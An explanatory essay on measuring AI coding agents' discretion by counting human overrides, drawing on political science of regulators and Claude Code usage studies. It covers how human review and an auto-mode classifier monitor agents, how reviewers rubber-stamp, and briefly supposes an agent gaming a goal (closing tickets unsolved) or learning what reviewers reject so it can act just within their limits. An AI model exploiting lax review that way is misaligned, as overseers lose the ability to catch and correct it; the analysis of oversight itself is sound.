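# Measuring the discretion of AI agents by how often people override or reverse them

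## What discretion is, and why anyone would count reversals

Discretion is the freedom a person or body has to choose when acting for someone else. A regulator that sets telephone charges under a statute has discretion, because the statute does not fix the charges. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that runs commands, edits files or uses other tools for its user. It has discretion when it is told to "fix the failing test" and the user has not specified which files to change. The person or body an agent acts for is called the principal, and handing over the decision is called delegation.

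Political scientists have long wanted to know how free regulators, central banks and similar bodies are from the politicians who set them up. One way to measure this is to count how often ministers, legislatures or courts overturn a body's decisions. The same method can be applied to AI agents by counting overrides, meaning human acts that reject, change, stop or undo an agent's decision. Agents' logs record these acts, so they are easy to count. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions in a stated set. A low rate may mean that an agent has a lot of freedom, but that depends on how discretion is defined and at which points in the agent's work a person can check it.

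### A ministry and its regulator, a user and a coding agent

Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, write about public bodies that voters do not elect and elected officials do not directly manage. They call the officials who create such a body principals, and those who govern with the powers it receives agents. A ministry may delegate because a regulator can build up expertise the ministry lacks, or can deal with problems case by case while ministers set the general terms. A government may also delegate to make a credible promise, as when it puts interest rates out of its successors' control, or to have somebody else take the blame for an unpopular price rise. The regulator can provide these benefits only if it has room to decide, but that room also lets it make decisions the ministry would not want. Thatcher and Stone Sweet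 call the resulting shortfall agency loss.

The ministry can reduce the loss by giving the regulator less discretion. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a paper in economic theory, explains that restricting an informed agent limits its ability to choose against the principal but also makes the decision less responsive to circumstances. For example, a regulator that may raise charges by at most 2% a year cannot do much damage, but it also cannot raise them enough when costs double.

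A user of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar trade-off. The user asks for a slow web page to load faster. The agent reads the code, decides that a database query is the cause, rewrites it, runs the tests and perhaps installs a library. Confirming each of these choices in detail would take most of the time the user hoped to save by delegating.

The classical theory assumes that the agent has interests of its own, such as leisure or a bigger budget, and recent writers on AI disagree about what takes the place of those interests in an AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, and that it diverges from what the principal wants for two reasons. The first is that the principal cannot fully specify the objective. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly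 closes them without solving the problem. The second is that the agent acts on information that the principal never sees and might have rejected. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes dispositions that the agent has inherited or developed and that diverge from the user's agenda. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that this is likely to change once agents act for many users and organizations whose objectives nobody else knows.

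This dispute matters little to someone counting reversals. They are interested in departures, meaning choices by the agent that its principal would not accept if fully informed. A misread instruction, a malicious web page or plain incompetence can cause a departure, and the user has the same reason to reject it in each case.

It is harder to identify the principal. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that the European Court of Justice acts as an agent, not a principal, when it quashes a European Commission decision, because the treaty's founders set it up as an agent whose tasks include monitoring other agents. A coding agent may also answer to several parties: the user who gives the task, the employer's administrator who can forbid certain modes of working, and the company that runs the model. An override rate computed from the user's clicks measures only the user's overrides.

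### Controls before the act and after it

*Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Pollack, 1999) distinguishes administrative procedures from oversight procedures. Administrative procedures set in advance what an agent may do, which legal instruments it may use and which steps it must follow. Oversight procedures let principals watch the agent's behaviour and then reward, punish or correct it, for instance by cutting its budget or overriding a decision through new legislation. For a coding agent, the controls before the act are the user's instructions, the permission rules in a settings file, and the sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a command can reach. The controls after the act are the user's refusals, corrections and reversals.

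A request for permission belongs with the later controls, even though the user sees the command before it runs, because the agent has already made its choice and the user decides only whether it stands. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text on American administrative law, likewise lists the White House's review of proposed regulations among the controls after the act.

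Granted discretion is the freedom that instructions, laws or permissions give an agent beforehand. Realized discretion is the freedom it has in practice, after all human review. Thatcher and Stone Sweet's "zone of discretion" is close to realized discretion. They define it as the sum of the powers the principal delegates minus the sum of the controls available to constrain or annul the agent's actions. But available controls may go unused. Pollack notes that monitoring can take a lot of time and still cover only a small part of what an agency does, and that principals, who may disagree, must usually decide to impose a sanction before it takes effect.

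*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the classic treatment of this gap. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In the model, an agent studies several possible projects and recommends one. The principal, who can always overrule the agent, separately tries to learn what the projects are worth and succeeds with a probability E that depends on her effort. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommended. If she fails, she approves the recommendation, because a project chosen blindly could easily be worse. An informed agent therefore effectively chooses the project with probability 1 − E, even though the principal keeps the right to decide.

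Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without examining it. In this model, it is sensible for an uninformed principal to rubber-stamp as long as her interests overlap somewhat with the agent's. Overload and urgency make it more common. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by picking the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off.

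An agent can also have less freedom than its mandate suggests. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, found that elected politicians have not widely taken back the formal powers of courts, regulators and central banks, and have often preferred other ways of curbing them. For example, the United States tried to paralyse the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, by blocking appointments to it. The body's formal mandate did not change, and a count of overturned rulings would not show its loss of freedom.

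### Latitude and its use

"Realized discretion" can still mean two things. One is how much an agent could get away with, measured by how likely a choice would be to survive if the agent's principal would not accept it. The other is how much the agent in fact decides by its own judgement rather than by following instructions. The two can easily differ. A coding agent that runs all night unwatched, but does only what the user's detailed plan lays down, has very wide latitude and uses none of it. Caughey et al. (2009) found a related split when they surveyed definitions of bureaucratic autonomy, and gave equal weight to forming goals independently and to being able to achieve the outcomes one wants.

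From here on, realized discretion means what an agent could do without being overruled. The standing rate measures this as the probability that a departure survives review. It equals 1 − r × s, where coverage (r) is the share of decisions that a human reviews and the catch rate (s) is the share of reviewed departures that the reviewer rejects. The standing rate is 1 if nobody reviews anything or if reviewers approve everything. The corresponding quantity in Aghion and Tirole's model is 1 − E, the probability that a recommendation the principal would have refused goes through.

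The reasons for this choice are partly practical. Measuring how far an agent uses its own judgement requires knowing whether the instructions had already settled each decision, and an ordinary log of approvals and rejections doesn't record this. But an investigator can establish coverage and the catch rate, because they are facts about the review. One method is the seeded test, in which a tester harmlessly slips proposals they know are unacceptable into a reviewer's stream and counts how many the reviewer catches.

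The standing rate is also needed to decide whether an arrangement is safe to leave running. An agent's behavior can change suddenly because of a new model version or a hostile instruction hidden in a document. If the reviewers go on as before, the standing rate is the chance that a resulting departure would get past them. It doesn't measure how often departures occur. The departure rate (p) is the share of the agent's decisions that are departures, and it can be zero even when the standing rate is 1. The override rate depends on both rates and on how often reviewers reject acceptable work.

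### How a person meets an agent's actions

Claude Code offers most of the arrangements in use, which Anthropic calls permission modes in its documentation. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and waits for the user to approve or refuse. This mode used to be the default. Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, where it called the default safe but conceded that a user could not start a large task and walk away.

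With plan approval, the user decides earlier and about more work at once. The agent explores the code, writes a plan, and ordinarily edits nothing until the user approves it. The user can let the agent proceed automatically, approve the plan but check each edit by hand, ask for changes, or rewrite the plan directly in a text editor. A different mode allows file edits in the working folder without a prompt, for people who would rather read all the changes together afterwards.

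With automatic approval, the user no longer makes the routine decisions. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions before they run. It blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile text that the agent has read. After a block, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Later versions also start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Users can also bypass permission checks almost entirely.

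A block by the classifier counts as a limit on granted discretion, because it works like a permission rule applied case by case. It is not an override, because no human performs it.

When nobody approves individual steps, a user can still interrupt the agent, which means stopping it mid-task to redirect it or take over. Anthropic examined millions of interactions and found that experienced users shifted towards automatic approval but also interrupted more often, according to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The last resort is rollback, which means undoing an action after the user has accepted it or the agent has carried it out, for example by restoring the earlier version of a file. A court does something similar when it annuls a regulator's decision a year later. Some actions cannot be rolled back, such as sending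 an e-mail to a customer.

### Neither capability nor reliability

An agent's discretion is different from its skill, though the two are easy to confuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy by the role a designer intends for the user, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job.

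There is some evidence of such a gap in use. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post with the main findings of the same study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The growth was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, we would expect a jump at each release, so Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise.

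An agent is reliable if its work is regularly acceptable, which in the terms above means a low departure rate. Its reliability does not determine how much discretion it has. A regulator with a spotless record may have to send every decision to the minister for signature, while a careless one may publish its rulings without anybody checking. A team that sees few overrides may conclude that its agent is reliable, which is a claim about p, or that it has wide discretion, which is a claim about the standing rate, but the same low number cannot establish both.

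### Two agents with the same figure

*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that congressional hearings and investigations of regulatory agencies would be rare whether the agencies did as they pleased or Congress controlled them so well that it seldom had to step in. Observers had taken this rarity as proof that Congress lacked control, but other evidence is needed to tell the two cases apart.

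Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. It acknowledges that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but also takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. The 3% figure alone is not enough to determine how much each factor contributes.

Suppose the logs of two agents both show 97 approvals and 3 rejections per hundred proposals. The first agent follows its instructions closely, and its user reads every proposal and rejects the few that go wrong. The second agent's user approves proposals without reading them, and occasionally rejects one by accident or because it came at a bad moment. If each agent proposed something unacceptable, the first user would very likely stop it, while the second would very likely let it through.

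## What political scientists learned from counting overturned decisions

Political scientists who study European regulators have faced the same problem as the team comparing two agents with 97 approvals each. In *Regulation after delegation*, Thatcher (2002) studied how far elected politicians controlled the bodies that regulate market competition in Britain, France, Germany and Italy once those bodies existed. Earlier comparisons had concentrated on the laws that set them up. Thatcher looked at how politicians used the powers those laws left them, mostly between 1990 and 2001.

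He took the reason from the American political scientist Terry Moe, who pointed out in 1985 that a principal's influence depends both on having a means of control and on using it. A minister must want to use a power and have the energy to do so, and can use the same power in opposite ways. For instance, a minister with the right to appoint a regulator can choose either a political crony or an independent-minded person.

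### Five indicators in four countries

Thatcher chose five indicators: agency heads' links to political parties, their departures before the end of a term, their length of tenure, the agencies' money and staff, and politicians' use of their powers to overturn decisions. He expected fewer party links, fewer early departures and longer tenure to go with greater independence, but he regarded all five as indications rather than proof.

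| Thatcher's indicators | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency heads and members with public party links, 1990–2001 | 0 of 33 | 21 of 46 | 5 of 13 | 30 of 41 |
| Resigned before the end of their term, 1990–2001 | 5 of 33 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 41 |
| Average tenure at the general competition authority | 6.4 years | 7.5 years | 7.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Staff of the general competition authority, 2000 | 547 | 110 | 262 | 137 |
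| Decisions or advice overturned by ministers | 14 recommendations (1990–1997) and 4 reports | no figure | 6 merger refusals (1973–2000) | no figure |

No government in the sample formally dismissed a regulator. Resignations were fairly rare and often had personal or professional causes, such as an attractive job elsewhere. Regulators typically stayed in office longer than ministers. Italy stood out for its party links, especially at its communications regulator, where almost every member had a clear affiliation. The agencies were small compared with the firms they dealt with. Thatcher left open whether a small budget made an agency dependent on the government, partly because writing rules may not take many people.

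Thatcher found much less data on overturned decisions, covering only mergers in two of the four countries. In Germany, the economics minister can allow a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has refused. Ministers did this six times between 1973 and 2000, the last time in 1989. In Britain, the Office of Fair Trading recommended whether to send a merger to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission for a full investigation, and the Secretary of State for Industry could accept or reject the recommendation. Ministers rejected 14 of these recommendations between 1990 and 1997. Thatcher found only four cases in which they rejected the Commission's reports.

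France has no comparable figure because the minister decided on mergers himself. The French competition authority gave advice when he asked for it, which he did for 78 of the 6,453 mergers his ministry recorded. A count of the authority's overturned merger decisions would be zero because the law had never given it the discretion to make any.

### The refusals and requests behind the German six

A German minister has few opportunities to overturn the cartel office's merger decisions, because he can act only after the office has refused a merger and the firms have asked him for permission. *Die Ministererlaubnis im Rahmen der kartellrechtlichen Fusionskontrolle* (2015), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the procedure. The cartel office judges a merger only by its effect on competition. The minister obtains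 an opinion from Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, and should decide within four months. He must allow the merger if its benefits to the whole economy outweigh the harm to competition, or if an overriding public interest justifies it.

A minister who thinks the office too lenient therefore cannot use this power to block a merger that the office has cleared. By Thatcher's figures, firms notified 15,594 mergers between 1990 and 2000 and the office refused 37 of them, or 0.2%. The minister could overturn only those 37 refusals. He granted no permissions in those years, so the overturn rate was zero out of 37.

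Over the longer period, the minister appears to have used the same power much more readily. *Die Ministererlaubnis als Element der deutschen Wettbewerbsordnung* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2018) lists every request since the procedure began in 1973. Firms made 16 requests up to 2000. The minister granted six, one of them only in part, and turned down five, while the firms withdrew the other five. The minister thus granted 38% of all requests and 55% of those that received a ruling, although this amounted to only six permissions in 27 years.

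Six more requests followed between 2002 and 2016. The minister granted three: to the energy companies E.ON and Ruhrgas, to two hospitals in north-eastern Germany, and to the supermarket chains Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann. He turned down one, and the firms withdrew the other two. In August 2019 the minister Peter Altmaier overruled the cartel office again and allowed a joint venture in slide bearings, according to MLex's *Zollern-Miba JV approval attracts criticism from German monopolies commission* (2019). Budzinski and Stöhr's *Der Ministererlaubnis-Fall Miba/Zollern* counts 22 earlier cases, making ten permissions from 23 requests in total. Opportunities to overrule the office still arise slowly. Of the three in-depth merger investigations it concluded in 2025, one ended in a refusal, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

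Withdrawn requests also affect the count. Budzinski and Stöhr observe that firms often drop a request once permission begins to look unlikely, possibly to protect their reputations. In three cases, firms did so before the Monopolies Commission had given its opinion. A firm can thus withdraw because of a minister's known views, and the record of the minister's rulings will not include the case.

A permission also does not show that the cartel office made a mistake. The minister leaves the office's finding about competition in place and decides on grounds that the law does not let the office consider, such as jobs or energy supply. Similarly, a user may reject a coding agent's sound edit because of a company plan that the agent knew nothing about. Such an override shows that the principal wanted a different outcome, but it is little evidence of the quality of the agent's work.

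The British rejection rate also depends on which cases are counted. The Office of Fair Trading considered 2,490 qualifying mergers between 1990 and 2000. Fourteen rejected recommendations would be about 0.6% of them, though the true rate is probably somewhat higher because the 14 come from a shorter period. Ministers sent 115 mergers on for full investigation, and four rejected reports would be about 3.5% of those. By any of these measures ministers usually followed the advice, but the counts don't explain why.

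### Control by other means, or accepted autonomy

Thatcher (2005), in *The third force?*, offered two explanations for why politicians in the four countries had made so little use of their formal powers. Politicians may have controlled the agencies by other methods, in which case they lost little through delegation and the agencies had little autonomy in practice. Or they may have accepted the agencies' autonomy because its benefits, together with the drawbacks of using formal controls, outweighed whatever they lost.

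There is some evidence that governments also control regulators in other ways. In his earlier article, Thatcher mentions dependence on government money and informal relationships as possible means of control, and notes that Britain's telecommunications regulator and Office of Fair Trading were in regular contact with ministers and officials. But researchers who made close studies of the telecommunications regulator disagreed about how independent it was. Regular contact can also make a government dependent on its regulator, which knows more about the industry.

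The German procedure gives an idea of the trouble that using a formal power can cause a minister. The Edeka permission led to accusations in court that the minister had been biased and had made procedural errors. Since 2017 a minister who departs from the Monopolies Commission's advice has had to give specific reasons. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a bill of August 2026, would let more third parties challenge a permission in court. A minister who mildly disagrees with the cartel office may reasonably decide that overruling it is not worth the trouble.

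The two explanations make opposite claims about how free the agencies were, but both can fit the same count of overturned decisions, just as a careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate. A minister with little time for a subject may overturn only two of the 200 decisions he would reject if he knew all the facts. He would have to find the other 198 to see how free the regulator is, but they are missing from the record of overturned decisions because he let them stand.

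Thatcher faced a similar puzzle one level down, when he asked why competition authorities blocked so few mergers. Firms might have feared the authorities so much that they never proposed a merger likely to fail, though he thought this unlikely of large companies. The authorities might also have lacked the staff to investigate more than a few cases, favoured mergers, or settled problems informally. Evidence from outside the count shows that informal control was possible. The Office of Fair Trading encouraged companies to consult it before proposing a merger and gave them confidential guidance. A company that dropped or redesigned its plans after such a talk would not appear among the refusals. This evidence does not show how often companies did so.

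### A regulator that knows the minister's limit

Political scientists call it anticipation when an agent avoids choices that it expects its principal to overturn. The power to overturn can then restrain the agent even if the principal never uses it. Moe's distinction between having a power and using it is a reason not to assume that formal controls work, but because of anticipation, a control that is never used may still be working.

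A simple example shows how anticipation hides in a count. A regulator decides how much telephone charges may rise this year. The minister would like a rise of 4%. Overturning the regulator's decision takes time and causes a public row, so he does it only if the decision is more than two percentage points away from what he wants. If x is the regulator's choice, m the minister's preferred figure and c the gap he will put up with, he overturns the decision when

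|x − m| > c.

With m = 4 and c = 2, any rise from 2% to 6% will stand, provided that the minister is paying attention.

An obedient regulator wants what the minister wants and chooses 4%. Another regulator might prefer 9%, perhaps because it has grown close to the telephone companies. If it knows the minister's limit, it chooses 6%, the highest figure the minister will let stand. If it knows the minister never checks, it chooses 9%. The minister overturns nothing in any of these cases, although the charges differ by as much as five percentage points.

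Now let a new minister take office who wants a rise of only 1% and has the same tolerance.

| Regulator | Rise under the old minister | Rise under the new minister | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 4% | 1% | 0 |
| Wants 9%, anticipates the minister | 6% | 3% | 0 |
| Wants 9%, unwatched | 9% | 9% | 0 |

The count is still zero throughout, but an investigator can now identify the unwatched regulator from its decisions, because it alone has not reacted to the change of minister. Tracking what an agency does when its principals change can therefore reveal something that a count of vetoes cannot. This still does not distinguish obedience from anticipation, since the obedient regulator and the anticipating one both lowered their figure by three points. To tell them apart, the investigator would need to know what each would have chosen if left alone.

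In this example the minister overturns a decision only if somebody misjudges the situation. A regulator that wrongly believes the old minister will tolerate a gap of three points will choose 7%, and he will overturn it. A regulator that has not noticed the change of minister will choose 6% again, and the new minister will overturn that. So a sudden run of vetoes may mean that the agent has misread its principal, or that the principal has changed his mind, while the agent's aims have stayed the same. An AI agent could anticipate vetoes in this way only if it could learn what its reviewers reject.

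### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Weingast and Moran carried out the best-known test of this kind. Their 1982 article had argued that Congress could firmly control an agency even if it rarely held hearings. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, their 1983 statistical study, examined the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. The commission had pursued an ambitious programme in the 1970s, and in 1979 and 1980 Congress attacked it in hearings and restricted its powers. Many observers concluded that the commission had done as it liked for years until Congress restrained it.

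Weingast and Moran reasoned that a change in the senators overseeing an agency would alter its work if Congress controlled the agency, but not if the agency were free of Congress. They measured senators' political positions by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives members of Congress for their votes. They then compared the scores of members of the Senate subcommittee responsible for the commission with the kinds of cases the commission pursued. The mix of cases changed when the subcommittee's membership did. Weingast and Moran concluded that Congress had been in control during the quiet years, and that the commission's activism had suited the senators who then oversaw it. By 1979 many of those senators had left the subcommittee and their successors wanted something else. The commission was still doing what the earlier senators had wanted, like the regulator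 in the telephone example who was still choosing the old figure when a new minister arrived.

This is better evidence than the number of hearings, because the two views predict different things about the commission's cases. But Timothy Muris, who had held senior posts at the commission, replied in 1986 that the case figures did not establish congressional control. In a longer critique in 1987, Moe objected that the argument largely left out the president, the courts and the commission's own leaders and staff, and that it did not convincingly explain how the senators got their way.

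Omitting the president is a particular problem for a study that infers influence from the commission's work and the subcommittee's views changing together. Presidents choose the commission's chairman, and voters who elect more liberal senators may also favour a more active president. The commission's work could then shift at the same time as the subcommittee's views, even if nobody at the commission considered the subcommittee. Data from periods when the president and the subcommittee wanted different things from the commission would help rule this out.

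The theory of anticipation also has a weakness, which is that its supporters can interpret a year with few interventions as a sign of firm control and one with many as a sign that control is being restored. Unless they specify beforehand what an uncontrolled agency would do differently, no record could count against the theory. Weingast and Moran did specify this, which gave their critics a definite claim to dispute.

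### The committees that check the European Commission

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, adopts many detailed measures under powers that EU laws give it, on matters such as food safety and customs. Under a system called comitology, it usually has to submit a draft to a committee of officials from the member states before adopting it. Comitology resembles step-by-step approval of a coding agent's commands more closely than German ministerial permission does, because the review is routine and comes before the measure takes effect.

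Regulation 182/2011 lays down two main procedures. In the advisory procedure, the Commission must take account of the committee's view but need not follow it. In the examination procedure, the member states vote, and the outcome depends on whether either side has a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the states and 65% of the EU's population. If the majority is in favour, the Commission adopts the measure. If it is against, the Commission may not adopt the measure, but can amend the draft or refer it to an appeal committee, in which the same states vote again. If neither side has a qualified majority, the committee has delivered "no opinion", and the Commission may normally adopt the measure. In certain cases, including measures to protect health, the Commission must go to the appeal committee first, and may adopt the measure if that committee also reaches no qualified majority.

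The European Commission's *Working of committees during 2019* (2021) records 1,729 opinions from 318 committees. The Commission referred 12 drafts to the appeal committee, all in health and consumer policy, or about 0.7% of the number of opinions. The appeal committee delivered no opinion on any of the 12, and the Commission adopted 11 measures after such deadlocks. The figures do not show what share of the opinions was negative. They also count a vote that ended in no opinion as an opinion, so one cannot treat all the opinions on drafts that were not referred as approvals.

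Some older laws still contain a further procedure that gives the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, the right to block a measure. In 2019 the Commission adopted 88 measures under this procedure, while Parliament used its right to block once and the Council never did.

The 12 referrals illustrate Pollack's point that an agent with several principals can exploit disagreements among them. If it takes a majority to punish or overrule the agent, it can move some way from what its principals want, so long as it does not provoke that majority against it. In these 12 cases the states could agree neither to stop the Commission nor to support it. A count of overrides would be zero, even though no qualified majority had approved any of the drafts. The same might happen with a coding agent that answers to a team, if the team's rules let a change through whenever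 its members disagree.

Researchers have long argued about what the committees are for. In 1997 Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer described the food law committees as places where national officials and Commission staff reason together about a problem and often persuade each other. On this view, the states rarely vote a draft down because discussion has improved it until most of them can support it. Pollack and others see the committees as a means of control. The Commission may then water down a draft that it expects the states to reject, and rejections will be just as rare.

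This dispute is part of an older one about the EU as a whole. *Obedient Servant or Runaway Eurocracy?* (Pollack 1995) contrasts scholars who believed that the member states remained dominant with others who believed that a runaway Commission and an activist court were eroding that dominance. Pollack complained that neither camp had produced testable claims about when EU institutions have influence of their own.

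Franchino (1998), in *Institutionalism and Commission's Executive Discretion*, tried to test the control view using the laws that gave the Commission its powers. He drew a sample of EU laws adopted between 1987 and 1993 and listed eight kinds of task that a law can give the Commission, from receiving information to taking binding decisions and managing spending programmes. A law scored one point for each kind of task it clearly assigned to the Commission. He used the score to measure the Commission's discretion and compared it with how strict a committee review the law imposed on the Commission afterwards. Laws that gave the Commission more discretion also imposed stricter review.

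The finding favours the control view, at least as an account of how governments designed the system, because governments that set up the committees only to solve problems together would have had less reason to choose a stricter procedure whenever they handed over more power. It is not decisive, because a technically difficult subject might lead governments both to delegate more and to want their experts closely involved. Franchino did find that the Commission received more discretion on highly technical matters, and less where the governments had to agree unanimously on the law. Differences between the governments' preferences explained little, which he attributed to poor data.

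His index also gives one point to every kind of task, whether the Commission only receives reports or makes binding rules. And because it is based on the text of the laws, it measures the discretion they grant. To learn how the committees work in practice, a researcher would have to compare the Commission's first drafts with the versions the states finally voted on, and find out who asked for each change and why.

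## Choosing which interventions to count, and out of what total

An override rate for an AI agent depends on which human acts are counted and out of what total. For example, up to 2000, German economics ministers granted 38% of merger requests if withdrawn requests are included in the total, and 55% if they are not. With an AI agent, one must also decide which acts to count, because a user has more ways to step in than a minister does. While an agent is working, its user can refuse a permission prompt, reject a plan, interrupt, redirect the agent with a new message, or take over the work. Users may do any of these because they disagree with the agent's choice, but they may also have other reasons.

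### Five ways of stepping in

A refused permission prompt is the most specific kind of intervention. The log holds both the command the agent proposed and the refusal, so an investigator knows exactly which choice the user rejected. The reason is less certain. A user may refuse to let the agent delete a folder because the project needs it, because they want to copy something out of it first, or because they clicked the wrong button.

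Counting refused prompts also misses much of what users object to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works. Of these, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 35% mentioned files the agent should not touch, and 34% a risky or destructive command. An agent that has misunderstood its task may ask permission for 20 harmless commands in a row. The user has no particular reason to refuse any of them, even if they would reject the whole approach once they saw where it led.

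Rejecting a plan is a better sign of that kind of disagreement, because the plan sets out the approach before the work starts. But users also send plans back to improve them. Someone who made a vague request may discover what they want only by reading the first plan, and then ask for something the agent could not have known about. A plan also contains many choices, and a rejection alone does not show which ones the user disliked.

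A log records when a user interrupts an agent, but the user may be reacting to the latest command, to something the agent did five minutes earlier, or to how long it is taking. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In one clear case of disagreement, a user asked for a change to a project's README file (its introductory document), and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

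Some interruptions are rejections of a plan. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the agent's last action was to hand over a finished plan, although such handovers make up only 0.1% of all its actions. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) An analyst who adds plan rejections to interruptions may therefore count the same rejection twice.

Redirecting means telling the agent to do something differently after it has finished its turn. Baumann and colleagues sorted these messages into corrections, in which the user supplies missing information or changes the approach; rejections, in which the user undoes or refuses the work; and failure reports, in which the user says the result is broken or wrong. Only a rejection is clearly aimed at a choice the agent made. A correction may be too, or it may just add a fact the agent never had, and a failure report may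 concern a fault that neither the user nor the agent could have foreseen.

The decision to count redirections matters a great deal. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after 45.7% of them, so including both gives a rate of 50.2%. A language model did the sorting, and it made mistakes. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, it was right 79 times about whether the user was pushing back at all, and 67 times about the exact label. If it errs equally often in both directions, the true share of turns with pushback, t, satisfies

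0.457 = 0.79t + 0.21(1 − t),

which gives about 43%. The overall figure would then be roughly right, but the division into kinds is less dependable.

Users also send new messages because they want something new. To replay recorded sessions with different agents, Kim, Wu and Kim (*SWE-WhatIf*, 2026) had to separate new requests from objections. For each thing a user wanted, they recorded what had led the user to ask for it or give it up, such as a failing test or a fact learned from the agent. They also had a model list the actions users had pushed back on, and replayed 89 sessions with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, on a score that combined the work completed with the number of messages the user had to send. This suggests that many of the objections concerned the agent's choices, since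 avoiding those choices would not help a user who had changed their mind. The evidence is indirect, because the users in the replays were simulated.

Taking over means that the user finishes the work by hand. They may have judged the agent's work to be very poor, or they may have always planned to do the last step themselves. Takeovers are also easy to miss, because the log may just end. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among those that ran into trouble, 19% of sessions by apparent novices at the task ended in failure without a line of code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A novice who gives up this way may never have refused or corrected anything, so a count of overrides would miss their dissatisfaction.

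### Why people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how these habits change with experience. Its Claude Code data covered whole sessions, so the researchers could see how long the agent worked and what made it stop. They used Claude to classify the sessions because privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the data by hand.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

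If that is right, an analyst can't track how much users overrule the agent by counting only refused prompts or only interruptions. An analyst who counted only refused prompts would see them fall as users switched to automatic approval, and might conclude that people had stopped supervising. One who counted only interruptions would see them nearly double.

The rise has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so part of the shift towards automatic approval may only reflect users eventually changing a setting. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, and a study would have to follow the same people over time to measure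 how much their habits changed.

Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The published list of reasons is incomplete, so the last row below gives the remainder.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
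| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change requirements during the task | 5% |
| Reasons not listed | 32% |

All of these count as overrides, but no row consists only of vetoes. The first row includes both correcting the agent's mistakes and giving it facts it had no way of knowing. The second includes interruptions of an agent that was doing too much as well as of a program that had frozen. Another 14% of interruptions came from people who had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% came from people whose requirements had changed.

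If these shares hold for experienced users, who interrupt 9 turns in 100, we can roughly estimate how many interruptions are objections. Counting only the first row as objections gives about 3 per 100 turns. Adding the second row and all the unlisted reasons gives about 7. The true number could be below 3, since people can supply missing context without disagreeing.

How often an agent asks questions also affects the count. When Claude stops to offer a choice between two approaches, the user's answer is not an override, because Claude has not yet decided. Such offers made up 35% of the times Claude stopped itself, and requests for approval or confirmation made up another 11%. With equally strict users, an agent that asks more often may have fewer of its choices overruled, which is a reason to report its questions alongside its overrides.

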